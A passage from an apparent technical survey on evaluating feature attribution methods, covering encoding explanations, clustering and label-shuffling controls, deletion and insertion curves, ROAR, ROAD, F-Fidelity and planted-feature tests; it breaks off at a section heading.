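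This advice seems to conflict with a common demand that explanations differ by class. DFKI's catalogue lists class-discriminativeness as an aspect of plausibility. An explanation for "car" should highlight different parts of an image from one for "dog". To measure this, researchers explain two classes, such as the most and least likely, for the same input. They then compute a distance or rank correlation between the two explanations, and less similarity counts as better.

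The two requirements are compatible, because the class-discriminativeness score is computed by changing the class explained for one input, while leakage arises when the explained class differs across inputs. However, the more strongly a method responds to the chosen class, the more it can leak when the user explains each point's predicted class. A high class-discriminativeness score is also weak evidence of faithfulness. If a two-class model's scores are always $s$ and $-s$, its gradients for the two classes are opposites whatever the model has learned. And if a model tells two similar bird species apart by small differences in the same features, faithful explanations of its raw scores for the two species should look alike.

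### Selections that work as a code

Some methods return a selection of features instead of a number for each. L2X trains a selector network to choose a few features and a predictor network to classify the input from those features alone. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, trained L2X on handwritten digits with only one pixel selected per image. Its accuracy was 96.0%, compared with 97.8% for a model that used the whole image. The selector had classified the digit itself and encoded the answer for the predictor in the position of the selected pixel, since one pixel's brightness can't identify a digit that well.

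The clustering test would give a high score to a selector that encodes the class label in its choice of features. A selection can be written as a vector with 1 for each selected feature and 0 for the rest. If the selector chose a different pixel for each digit class, the vectors would form ten perfectly separate clusters, even if all ten pixels were blank.

To expose such codes, Jethani and colleagues developed EVAL-X, which trains a new predictor on random subsets of features so that it cannot learn the code. Under EVAL-X, the accuracy of L2X's selections fell from 96.0% to 11.4%, about chance for ten digits. Jethani and colleagues' own method, REAL-X, trains its predictor on random subsets from the start, and its accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 86.7%. Two radiologists ranked four methods on 50 chest X-rays by whether the selected features contained enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X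 had an average rank of 1.08, and L2X came last with 3.57.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define the problem exactly. Suppose a method selects the features $v$, whose values are $a$, and let $E_v$ record whether the method selected exactly those features. The explanation is encoding if, for some selections that occur with positive probability, the label $y$ still depends on $E_v$ once the values are known:

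$$y \not\perp E_v \mid x_v = a$$

In one example, a method shows a patient's height when pneumonia is likely and the patient's hair colour when it is not. Neither value is related to pneumonia, but the choice between them reveals the diagnosis.

Encoding can also occur when every selected feature is relevant. In another of their examples, $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fair coin flips. If $c = 1$, the label equals $a$ with probability 0.9, and if $c = 0$, it equals $b$ with probability 0.9. The explanation shows $a$ when $c = 1$ and $b$ when $c = 0$, but never $c$. Given only $a = 1$, the label is 1 with probability 0.7, because $a$ affects the label only half the time. But the method selects $a$ only when $c = 1$, so knowing that it selected $a$ raises the probability to 0.9. A reader who took the explanation at face value would wrongly conclude that $c$ was irrelevant.

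ROAR, a test that removes the selected features and retrains the model, does not detect this. Without the selected coin, the other coins don't help predict the label, so the explanation gets the best possible score. FRESH, another removal test, fails on the same example.

EVAL-X detects encoding only weakly. No encoding explanation can get the best possible EVAL-X score, but some score higher than explanations that don't encode. In the coin example, the encoding explanation has an average log-likelihood of −0.44, against −0.61 for always showing $a$. Puli and colleagues therefore propose STRIPE-X, which subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score. The penalty is a weight, which they set to 20, times the information that $E_v$ adds about the label beyond the selected values. It lowers the encoding explanation's score in the coin example to about −2.5. They prove that, for any encoding explanation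 and any non-encoding one, a large enough weight ranks the non-encoding one higher.

They also compared the tests on images made of four patches. Two patches showed animals, and the colour of the other two determined whether the label came from the upper or the lower animal. Higher scores are better, and −0.69 is the log-likelihood of guessing.

| What the explanation shows | Encoding? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
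|---|---|---|---|---|
| The colour and the animal that counts | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the lower animal | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| A patch whose position signals the class | Yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| The patch that best supports the prediction | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| The animal that counts, without the colour | Yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

Only STRIPE-X scores all three encoding explanations below both of the others. It also detected encoding in REAL-X. When limited to one patch, REAL-X showed the animal that determined the label but not the colour in every image, so training on random subsets had not prevented encoding.

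Puli and colleagues found the same fault in the language model Llama 3. They asked it to judge the sentiment of short film reviews and list all the words it relied on. Each review ended with a sentence that determined which of two adjectives described the film. In over 70% of cases, the model listed the right adjective but left out that sentence.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows how easy it is to game EVAL-X. It explained a model's predictions on film reviews with words associated with the predicted label, using nothing from the model except those predictions. With 10 to 100 tokens (words or parts of words), these explanations always scored too high for EVAL-X to flag encoding. They would probably do well in the clustering test too, because explanations for the same label would tend to share words.

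Explanations produced by a trained network are the most at risk of encoding the label, because training can discover a code for it. A fixed formula such as integrated gradients has no training that could discover one, but keeping only the top features of its vectors could still leave out a feature like $c$.

### Clustering the inputs and the outputs

The easiest controls run the same clustering on simpler data. To test the raw inputs, the researcher should put the features on a common scale, then cluster the same points with the same algorithm and number of clusters, and compute the same agreement score. If the inputs score about as high as the attributions, the attributions added little. If the inputs score much lower, the extra class information came from the model or from how the researcher explained the model, though it may be no more than the model's prediction.

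Clustering the target output, which is a single number per point, tests for that. If the outputs match the labels as well as the attributions do, the attribution score is not evidence that the method divided the credit correctly. In the product example, the inputs score 50% and the outputs 100%, so the Shapley values, which also score 100%, do no better than the outputs alone.

Clusters of attributions can also match the class labels better than clusters of outputs do. For example, a 1 and a 7 may get equally low scores for "3", while their attributions show different strokes counting against "3". If the vectors combine attributions for several classes, a fair comparison uses the scores for all of those classes. Attributions that match the labels less well than the outputs aren't necessarily bad, because two points can get the same output for different reasons.

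Bensmail ran a control of this kind in the study of gene-based tumour classifiers, which clustered trained models by their average attribution vectors instead of clustering data points. Clustering the models by their predicted probabilities gave a single group in 97 of 100 data splits, and the adjusted Rand index between these clusters and the attribution clusters was only 0.011. That suggests the attribution clusters did not simply reproduce the predictions. But the index is zero whenever one clustering puts everything in a single group and the other does not, so the low value may add little information beyond the 97 single-group splits. Models in different attribution clusters disagreed in their predictions 2.7 times as often as models in the same cluster. Using the same number of clusters in both clusterings would make the comparison more informative.

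### Shuffling the labels

The simplest version of this control keeps the clusters and shuffles the labels among the points. In the earlier example of 100 points, cluster 1 held 60 points, 50 of them from class A. After shuffling, it would contain 36 points from class A on average, with a standard deviation of 2.4, so chance does not explain the real match. But this control does not rule out leaked labels, which also produce a better match than chance, so an attribution that merely repeats the output would pass easily.

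A researcher can test whether the choice of class leaks into the attributions by explaining a randomly chosen class for each point and comparing the clusters with these random choices. For example, the researcher could take many copies of the failing machine with readings (2, 1, 2) and toss a coin for each to decide which score to explain. The "failing" explanations would all be (3, 1, −2) and the "sound" ones would all be (−1.5, −0.5, 2), so the clusters would match the coin tosses perfectly even though the machines are identical. Any agreement above chance in this control means that explaining each point's own predicted class would inflate the real score.

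A more thorough version shuffles the labels before training and repeats the whole procedure with the new model. On held-out points, the clusters should agree with the shuffled labels only at chance level. If agreement is higher, the labels have entered the procedure at some step after training, for example because the user computed attributions for each point's recorded class. The clusters can still agree closely with the new model's own predictions, since completeness also holds for a model that has learned only noise. If agreement with the predictions is as high as the original score, the original score is not evidence that the attributions reflect real class features.

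Bensmail's results also show why finding as many clusters as classes is not enough to validate the explanations. Models trained on shuffled labels were 90.6% accurate, worse than the 93.1% from always predicting the more common class. Choosing the number of clusters by silhouette score still gave an average of two over 20 data splits, which someone expecting two classes could easily have taken as confirmation.

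The similarities between the explanations did distinguish the real models from the shuffled ones. With real labels, every pair of vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5. In two versions of the shuffled experiment, only 51% and 67% of pairs did.

In another of Bensmail's controls, models could rely on either of two identical copies of one signal. The procedure found five clusters among 50 runs, but they differed only in how the models split credit between the copies, so they did not represent five different reasons for the predictions.

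### Random attributions

Replacing every attribution vector with random numbers should bring the adjusted Rand index to about zero. If it doesn't, the clustering procedure is using the labels. Take two classes of 50 points each, with 784 random numbers per point. Each vector is included in its own class average, so it tends to lie slightly closer to that average than to the other. This effect adds up over 784 features, and about 99.7% of the vectors are closer to their own class average. If k-means starts from the class averages, as in Honegger's experiments, its first assignment matches the labels almost perfectly on pure noise. With 20 features, about two thirds of the vectors are still closer to their own class average.

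A second kind of random attribution keeps the real sums. The researcher draws a vector of random numbers, then adds the same amount to every entry so that its sum matches that of the real vector. The score shows how well completeness alone separates the classes when the credit is divided at random. A bad method that put the whole sum on one feature would separate them more strongly, so this score is not an upper limit. The score for the outputs alone is a better guide to that case.

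Shuffling the entries within each real vector, differently for each point, keeps both the sum and the length of the vector. If the score does not drop, it does not depend on which features received the credit. Shuffling the entries the same way for every point leaves all the distances unchanged, so the score cannot change. A method that always swapped the credit for temperature and vibration would therefore get the same clustering score as the correct attributions, and no control based on these distances can reveal the error. Randomising the model's weights instead checks whether the attributions depend on what the model has learned.

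### Removing the sum

The researcher can also remove the sum directly, by subtracting each vector's mean from its entries:

$$a_i \leftarrow a_i - \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} a_j$$

Every vector then sums to zero. In the product example this changes the scores as follows.

| Attribution | Original score | Score after subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values $(f/2, f/2)$ | 100% | 50% |
| All credit to the first feature $(f, 0)$ | 100% | 100% |
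| Gradient $(x_2, x_1)$ | 50% | 75% |

The Shapley values all become (0, 0), so their perfect score came entirely from the sum. A large drop like this shows that the original score depended on the sum. But the arbitrary attribution $(f, 0)$ becomes $(f/2, -f/2)$ and keeps its perfect score, so a stable score doesn't show that the method credited the right features. The gradient's score improves only because the subtraction happens to move the attributions for both positive inputs to (0, 0).

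Dividing each vector by its sum gives each feature's share of the total. This also exposes the arbitrary attribution, because $(f, 0)$ becomes $(1, 0)$ for every input. But the shares become huge when positive and negative attributions nearly cancel, so the researcher should exclude points with sums close to zero and report how many were excluded.

### Merging classes and looking for the hidden ones

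The last control uses labels that the model was never given. It adapts a test for training-data attribution, which explains a prediction by identifying influential training examples instead of input features. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020) requires, at minimum, that the training example such a method ranks as most similar belong to the class that the model predicted.

*DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024) describes a harder version of the test, in which the researcher merges the original classes at random into larger ones and trains a new model on the merged labels. The top-ranked training example should still come from the same original class as the test point. Merging at random makes it unlikely that the members of a merged class share a feature that the model could use for all of them. With $C$ equally common original classes, random rankings would pass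 $1/C$ of the time.

For feature attributions, the researcher could merge the ten digits into five random pairs, such as 3 with 7, train a model to recognise the pairs, and then check whether the attribution vectors for the pair "3 or 7" separate into 3s and 7s. Label leakage can reveal the pair but not directly the digit, because neither the training labels nor the choice of class to explain distinguishes a 3 from a 7.

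The researcher should cluster each pair of digits separately. Vectors that identified the pair perfectly but held no information about which of its two digits was present would still give an adjusted Rand index of 0.62 when their five clusters were compared with all ten digits. Within a single pair, such vectors would score about zero.

This control detects the false attribution that scored higher than the exact one in the earlier example with two routes to the positive class. If the two positive groups are the hidden classes, the exact attributions, (1, 0) for one group and (0, 1) for the other, separate them perfectly, while the false attribution cannot separate them because it is (1, 0) for both.

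A good score still has to be compared with the input and output controls, this time within each merged class. The pixels alone may separate 3s from 7s. The outputs may also differ, for instance if the model is more confident about 7s. The most convincing result is a high score for the attributions when the inputs and outputs both score low.

A poor score is harder to interpret because, as Yolcu and colleagues note, the test assumes the model learns to tell the hidden classes apart. If the model has found one stroke that 3s and 7s share and the other digits lack, faithful attributions for 3s and 7s would fall in the same cluster. The retrained model may also use different features from the original one, so a good result is stronger evidence for the attribution method in general than for the explanations of the original model.

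## Testing by removing the features marked important

If an attribution is faithful, removing the features it ranks highest should change the output more than removing other features. A removal test checks this on the trained model, so it can detect errors that don't lower the clustering score. For example, the false attribution that gave $x_1$ all the credit in the two-route model $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$ got a perfect clustering score. It fails a removal test at the input (0, 1), where removing $x_1$ doesn't change the output and removing $x_2$ lowers it from 1 to 0.

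Removal can also detect when an attribution swaps the credit between two features, which the clustering controls cannot. Setting the failing machine's temperature to the average lowers the toy network's "failing" score by 4, while doing the same to its vibration lowers the score by 2. An attribution that swapped their credit would rank vibration first and do worse on the removal test.

### Deletion and insertion curves

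To draw a deletion curve, the researcher replaces the highest-ranked feature with a fill value, such as zero or the feature's average, and records the target output. The researcher then replaces the next feature as well, and continues until only fill values remain. A good ranking makes the output fall quickly, so a small area under the curve is better. An insertion curve starts from an input made entirely of fill values and restores the features in the same order, so a large area is better.

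Suppose a "failing" score is computed from five on-off signals, all of them on. Two thermometers are redundant: either one adds 0.6 to the score, and both together add no more. Vibration adds 0.25, noise adds 0.15 and a door sensor adds nothing. The Shapley values are 0.3 for each thermometer, 0.25 for vibration, 0.15 for noise and 0 for the door sensor. Another attribution gives one thermometer the full 0.6 and the other 0, which moves the second thermometer into a tie for fourth place with the door sensor.

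| Features replaced or restored | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, Shapley order | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Deletion, rival order | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Insertion, Shapley order | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Insertion, rival order | 0 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.79 |

Straight lines join the points, so each end value counts half. The area in the top row is $(0.5 + 1 + 0.4 + 0.15 + 0 + 0)/5 = 0.41$.

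Deletion favours the Shapley order, because the score drops by 0.6 only when both thermometers are removed. Insertion favours the rival order, because one thermometer is enough to add the 0.6. Deletion therefore tests which features are necessary for the output, and insertion tests which are sufficient. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) combines them by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area, which would give 0.30 for the Shapley order and 0.22 for the rival. Sarpong and Commey note that in work on text, the drop after removing the top words is usually called comprehensiveness, and the drop after keeping only the top words is usually called sufficiency.

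### Faithfulness correlation and infidelity

Deletion and insertion use only the order of the features. Two other scores also use the numbers, by treating an attribution as a prediction of how much the output will change. Let $I$ be a random vector of amounts to subtract from the features, and let $\phi$ be the attribution per unit of each feature, as with a gradient. Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, give both scores in the same notation:

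$$\text{faithfulness correlation} = \mathrm{corr}_I\big(I^\top \phi,\; f(x) - f(x - I)\big)$$

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top \phi - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Integrated gradients and Shapley values already include the distance from the reference input, so the predicted change is the sum of the removed features' attributions. Multiplying by $I$ would count the distance twice.

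Faithfulness correlation measures whether larger predicted changes go with larger real ones. Infidelity measures how far the predicted changes are from the real ones, so lower is better. The table shows both for the failing machine, with removed readings set to the average. The last row is for the plainly bad attribution $(0, 2, 0)$.

| Attribution | Infidelity, one feature removed | Infidelity, all removed | Infidelity, all seven subsets | Correlation, all seven subsets |
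|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0 | 4 | 1.14 | 0.94 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.74 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Shapley value | 0.67 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| All credit to vibration | 6.67 | 0 | 4.57 | 0.17 |

Removing all the features at once tests only completeness, so the bad attribution passes. Removing one feature at a time makes gradient times input look perfect, even though that method overstates the joint effect of temperature and vibration. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019), which introduced infidelity, proves that the choice of perturbations partly determines which method scores best. The gradient is optimal for tiny changes to one feature. Occlusion, which records the drop in output when each feature is removed alone, is optimal for single removals, and Shapley values are optimal for a particular weighting of subsets.

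Doubling every Shapley value would leave the correlation at 0.97 but raise the infidelity over all subsets to 4.57, as high as for the bad attribution. Correlation is the better choice if only relative importance matters, and infidelity is better if users will read the attributions as amounts. The correlation measure comes from *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020), which treats faithfulness, low sensitivity to small input changes, and low complexity as desirable properties.

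### Inputs unlike the training data

The main objection to all these scores is that an input with features removed is unlike anything the model was trained on. The network may give a photograph full of grey holes a low score for its class because the holes disrupt its prediction, whether or not the missing pixels mattered.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They took photographs from ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled images, and replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But when they trained the same kind of network from scratch on images altered this way, its accuracy was 63.53%. The altered images still contained most of the information needed to recognise the objects,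 so most of the original drop occurred because the first network had not been trained on images like these.

A simple precaution is to remove fewer features. Gevaert and colleagues mask at most 15% of the pixels when they compute deletion scores, because images become less representative as more pixels are masked. This reduces the problem but limits the test to the highest- or lowest-ranked features.

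### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a more thorough solution called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It ranks the pixels of every training and test image by attribution, replaces a share of the top pixels with the average colour, and trains new networks on the modified images. A better attribution method should cause a larger drop in accuracy. They applied ROAR to 18 attribution methods and three sets of photographs, removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels, and trained five networks for each setting.

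They first checked the idea on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, using a reversed ranking that put those four last. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly as features were removed, which made the worst possible ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until 75% of the features were gone and only the informative ones remained.

On photographs, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient that discards negative signals during the backward pass) all did worse than a random ranking. They were also no better than an edge-detection filter that doesn't use the model. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random. Both compute attributions for several noisy copies of an image, then SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared attributions and VarGrad takes their variance.

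This result may not count against the three basic methods, because ROAR tests a retrained model instead of the original. Gevaert and colleagues argue that ROAR measures which pixels carry information in the data, not which pixels the original model used, and they leave it out of their benchmark for that reason. Suppose a model uses only one of the two redundant thermometers, and an attribution correctly gives that thermometer all the credit. After that thermometer is removed, a new model can learn to use the other one and be just as accurate. ROAR would then rate the correct attribution no better than one that credited the useless door sensor.

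Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining produces a different model and that redundant features can hide a drop in accuracy until all of them are removed. They remove features in several stages so that the drop becomes visible. This works if the ranking puts the redundant features close together, but a faithful attribution would rank the unused thermometer near the bottom. A large drop after retraining is therefore stronger evidence for an attribution than a small drop is against it.

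### Better filling-in

Another problem with ROAR is that removing pixels leaves a hole whose shape or position can reveal the class. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a hole on the same side. A retrained network can then use the hole to predict the class, so its accuracy stays high and the good attribution gets a bad score.

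Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured this leakage on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network on masks that recorded which pixels an attribution method had selected, but not their colours. The network reached almost 80% accuracy with one method's masks, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

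Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the removed pixels hard to detect. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal neighbours. If neighbouring pixels are missing too, it solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little random noise to hide the regular pattern.

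When removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour, removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first gave unrelated rankings of eight attribution methods. The rank correlation was −0.01 with retraining and 0.01 without. ROAD's filling method raised these correlations to 0.61 and 0.58. It also made the rankings with and without retraining similar, with correlations of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were. Rong and colleagues conclude that retraining is unnecessary. Skipping it cuts the time to evaluate one method from about 65 minutes to 33 seconds, and means that the test again evaluates the original model.

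A benchmark can rank methods consistently and still rank them wrongly. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) processed attribution maps without using the model or the data. This cannot add information about the model, yet it often improved the ROAR scores. They trace the improvement to a bias towards blurry masks and find the same pattern in ROAD. The bias is plausible because a network can partly guess scattered missing pixels from their surroundings, whereas a blurry mask removes whole regions. Yeh and colleagues suggest removing square patches instead of random pixels for a similar reason. A fair comparison of two methods should therefore blur both sets of maps to the same degree, or at least check whether blurring one set changes the result.

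### Fine-tuning on random masks

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) avoids leakage by briefly fine-tuning a copy of the trained model on inputs with random parts removed, so that it is used to missing features before the test. The random masks do not depend on any attribution, so their shapes cannot reveal the class, and the same copy works for every attribution method. The test removes a random subset of the top-ranked features, never a larger share of the input than was removed during fine-tuning.

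To check the scores, they took attributions from an established method and replaced growing shares of them with noise. This gave six versions with a known order of quality, assuming the original attributions were good. The table shows how well each test recovered that order on photographs when the top-ranked features were removed first. The signs are set so that 1 means the correct order and −1 means the exact reverse.

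| Attributions and dataset | Plain removal | ROAR | Random partial removal | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared SmoothGrad, CIFAR-100 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Squared SmoothGrad, Tiny ImageNet | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the second row, ROAR rated the noisiest attributions best. Much of the improvement comes from removing only part of the top features, since doing so matches F-Fidelity in three rows without any fine-tuning. All four tests scored perfectly when the lowest-ranked features were removed first. On short film-review sentences, plain removal scored perfectly whether the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked features were removed first, so unfamiliar inputs do more harm with some kinds of data than with others.

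The experiment is limited evidence for F-Fidelity. Noise is an easy fault to detect, and results from six degraded versions of one method may not hold for comparisons between different methods. Fine-tuning also changes the model slightly. The fine-tuned copy may learn to use a redundant feature that the original ignored, although this is less likely than with a network trained from scratch.

### The fill value can pick the winner

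Even without retraining, the fill value favours attribution methods that use the same reference input. For $f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2$ at (1, 5), integrated gradients gives (3, 5) with the reference (0, 0) and (3, 1) with the reference (0, 4), and each attribution is exact for its own reference. The first ranks $x_2$ higher, and the second ranks $x_1$ higher. If the fill value is zero, removing $x_2$ lowers the output from 8 to 3, while removing $x_1$ lowers it only to 5, so the first attribution scores better. If the fill values are (0, 4), removing $x_1$ lowers the output to 5, while removing $x_2$ lowers it only to 7, so the second scores better.

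In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove a related result for all linear models. When removed features are set to zero, gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE (which masks random parts of an image) get the best possible deletion score. If the researcher instead adds random noise to a feature, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad do best, because the size of the resulting change in output depends on the feature's weight, not its value.

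They also compared more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs with different fills, including black, blurred and noisy ones. The deletion rankings changed greatly with the fill. The insertion rankings were more stable, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike any in the training data. An insertion score may therefore mostly reflect how quickly a method makes a strange image look normal again.

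No existing fill both removed information well and kept the images familiar to the network. The network still made confident predictions for most images that consisted entirely of fill. Realistic fills can also put back the feature they are meant to remove. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. An image generator would replace the snow with more snow, so removing the feature the classifier uses would not change the prediction. Their own fill is an image optimised to bring the activity in the network's second-to-last layer close to zero. It offers a better compromise than the others, but it has to be optimised separately for each model. Until researchers agree on a fill, they should report removal scores for several, including one that matches none of the attribution methods' reference inputs.

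### Magnitudes as well as ranks

Adding 1 to every attribution in the five-signal example would give the useless door sensor a score of 1 and each thermometer 1.3. This would be a much worse explanation, but the deletion and insertion curves would stay the same because the order of the signals would not change.

Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, correct this with Magnitude Aligned Scoring. After $k$ steps of insertion, let $MR_k$ be the output, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and let $DR_k$ be the share of the total attribution that belongs to the restored features:

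$$DR_k = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} |a_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{d} |a_i|}$$

The insertion score is the area under $MR_k - |MR_k - DR_k|$, so it falls when the attribution accumulates faster or slower than the output. In the five-signal example, the Shapley values score 0.65 instead of 0.71, and adding 1 to each lowers the score to 0.53. The rival attribution scores 0.79 because its shares match its insertion curve exactly. Magnitude Aligned Scoring for insertion therefore gives a higher score when one of two redundant features gets all the credit, which reflects a choice about how to define credit rather than a correction of an error.

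In one of Walker and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a warplane, a version of integrated gradients scores 0.992 and guided backpropagation scores 0.975. The penalty for misaligned magnitudes reverses the order, lowering the scores to 0.809 and 0.908. They consider the new order correct because the integrated-gradients map is noisier. But a noisy map may be faithful to a network that uses scattered pixels, and guided backpropagation did no better than random in the ROAR experiments. The case for using magnitudes is sound, but this example mainly shows that the score gives cleaner maps higher values.

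### Language models and recent results

Deleting words from a sentence can also produce text unlike anything a language model has seen. A softer test keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score and sets the numbers that represent the other words inside the model to zero. Huang and Chan (2026) found in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that methods do better on this test if they give every word a high score. On film reviews with the language model Llama, random attributions kept 80 words on average, while integrated gradients and similar methods kept about 20. The random attributions scored 0.132 for sufficiency, and none of the six established methods exceeded 0.089.

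Huang and Chan correct this by raising all of a method's scores to a power that makes their average equal a chosen share of words. For example, squaring the scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 lowers the expected share from 50% to 36%. They then compare methods at the same share, for shares from 5% to 95%.

With this correction, random attributions had the lowest average sufficiency on both Llama and Mistral, another language model. But for comprehensiveness, they still beat three established methods on one model and two on the other. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, did best on both, with 0.919 against 0.779 for random attributions on one model, but only 0.520 against 0.499 on the other. Methods generally beat random attributions only when the chosen share was above about half of the words. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need that much context or the methods put the top words in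 the wrong order. A removal test on a language model needs a random ranking as a control, because a score that looks good may be no better than chance.

Researchers have also begun to produce attributions by optimising removal scores directly. Decker and colleagues mix several methods' attributions with weights that minimise infidelity, and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* optimises the areas under the insertion and deletion curves. A high insertion score shows only that the retained pixels produce the right output, so *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) optimised the insertion curve and then examined the network's hidden layers to check whether the network still computed the output in the same way. It found that even all-black inputs could produce high confidence. A good removal score is therefore weaker evidence for an attribution that was optimised to get it.

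## Testing against models whose reasons are known

A removal test judges attributions by how a model's output changes when its inputs are altered, but the alteration itself can cause the change. Researchers can avoid this by using a model whose reasons they know and comparing the attributions with those reasons. To get such a model, they can force a network to rely on a planted feature, set its weights by hand, keep part of the input from affecting the output, or use a formula whose terms show each contribution.

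### Planting a feature the model must use

If every photograph of one class has a watermark, a network may still ignore the watermark and recognise the objects instead. Zhou, Booth and colleagues, in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, address this by first making the original content less informative. In a two-class task, they keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. A model that uses only the original content then has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. With $r = 0.5$, the new labels are random. They then add the watermark to all images with one of the new labels, so that it predicts the label perfectly. A network that gets 95% of 200 test images right must be using the watermark, since guessing would reach that accuracy less than once in $10^{43}$ attempts.

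The score is the share of the total attribution that falls inside the planted region $F$:

$$\text{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |a_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{d} |a_i|}$$

The region has to include every place where a planted feature could appear. If one class has a watermark at the top and the other has one at the bottom, a network can recognise the second class by the empty top edge, so attributions there may be correct.

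Zhou and colleagues trained 100 image classifiers, each on two species of bird and one planted change (a watermark, blur, noise, or a shift in brightness or hue). They kept the 70% of networks that were more than 95% accurate and tested gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP on them. No method consistently put close to 100% of its attribution on the planted region. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the region covered 40% of the image. An attribution spread evenly over the image would have scored 40%, so SHAP was about halfway between that and a perfect score.

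The methods detected a watermark's presence better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues think the networks checked for the watermark and otherwise defaulted to the other class. Methods that alter the input can easily hide a watermark but are unlikely to create one. SHAP also assigned less importance to fainter watermarks, although the networks relied on them too. This is a serious weakness in practice, because people are most likely to miss faint clues without help.

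When $r$ is above 0.5, the original content is informative too, and the right share for the watermark depends on how one defines credit. Zhou and colleagues use the Shapley value, which gives the watermark a share of at least $1.5 - r$ if the classifier is perfect. Suppose $r = 0.8$. Accuracy is 50% with no features, at most 80% with the original content and 100% with the watermark. The watermark therefore adds 50 points if it comes first and at least 20 if it comes second. The average is at least 35 of the 50 points gained, or 70%. SHAP followed this pattern for watermarks, but most other combinations of method and planted change did not. However, the minimum applies to shares of accuracy over a dataset, while the methods explain single outputs, so a deviation is weaker evidence of error than a low score at $r = 0.5$.

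Even at $r = 0.5$, a network with high accuracy must use the planted feature, but it may also use others. Take a score of $10w + b$, where $w$ is 1 with a watermark and −1 without, and $b$ is an irrelevant brightness value between −1 and 1. The sign of the score always gives the right class, but an exact attribution can assign up to 1/11 of the credit to brightness, because brightness changes the score without changing the class. This weakens Zhou and colleagues' argument that such distractions are small because they account for at most the 5% of images that the network gets wrong. An attribution that gives the planted feature a 91% share may therefore be exactly right, but such distractions probably don't explain a share of 69%.

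Without relabelling, it is even harder to know which features a model relies on. An earlier test placed dogs and birds on different backgrounds and treated the background as the correct explanation because it was enough for high accuracy. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same data and found that the animals alone were also enough, so high accuracy doesn't show which of the two a model used.

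Zhou and colleagues also tested attention, the weights with which some networks combine information from different words. People often read these weights as importance scores. In beer reviews with random labels, they changed every article to "the" in one class and to "a" in the other. The networks were over 97% accurate, so they must have relied on the articles. Yet articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, received only 10.3% of the attention on average over 11 training runs. In a harder version, only the articles in the second half of each review matched the label. The useless articles in the first half received 12.6% of the attention and the useful ones 12.0%.

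Planted features can also expose false attributions that get a perfect clustering score. If a network relies only on a watermark, an attribution that assigns all importance to one pixel outside the watermark has an Attr% of zero.

### Setting the weights by hand

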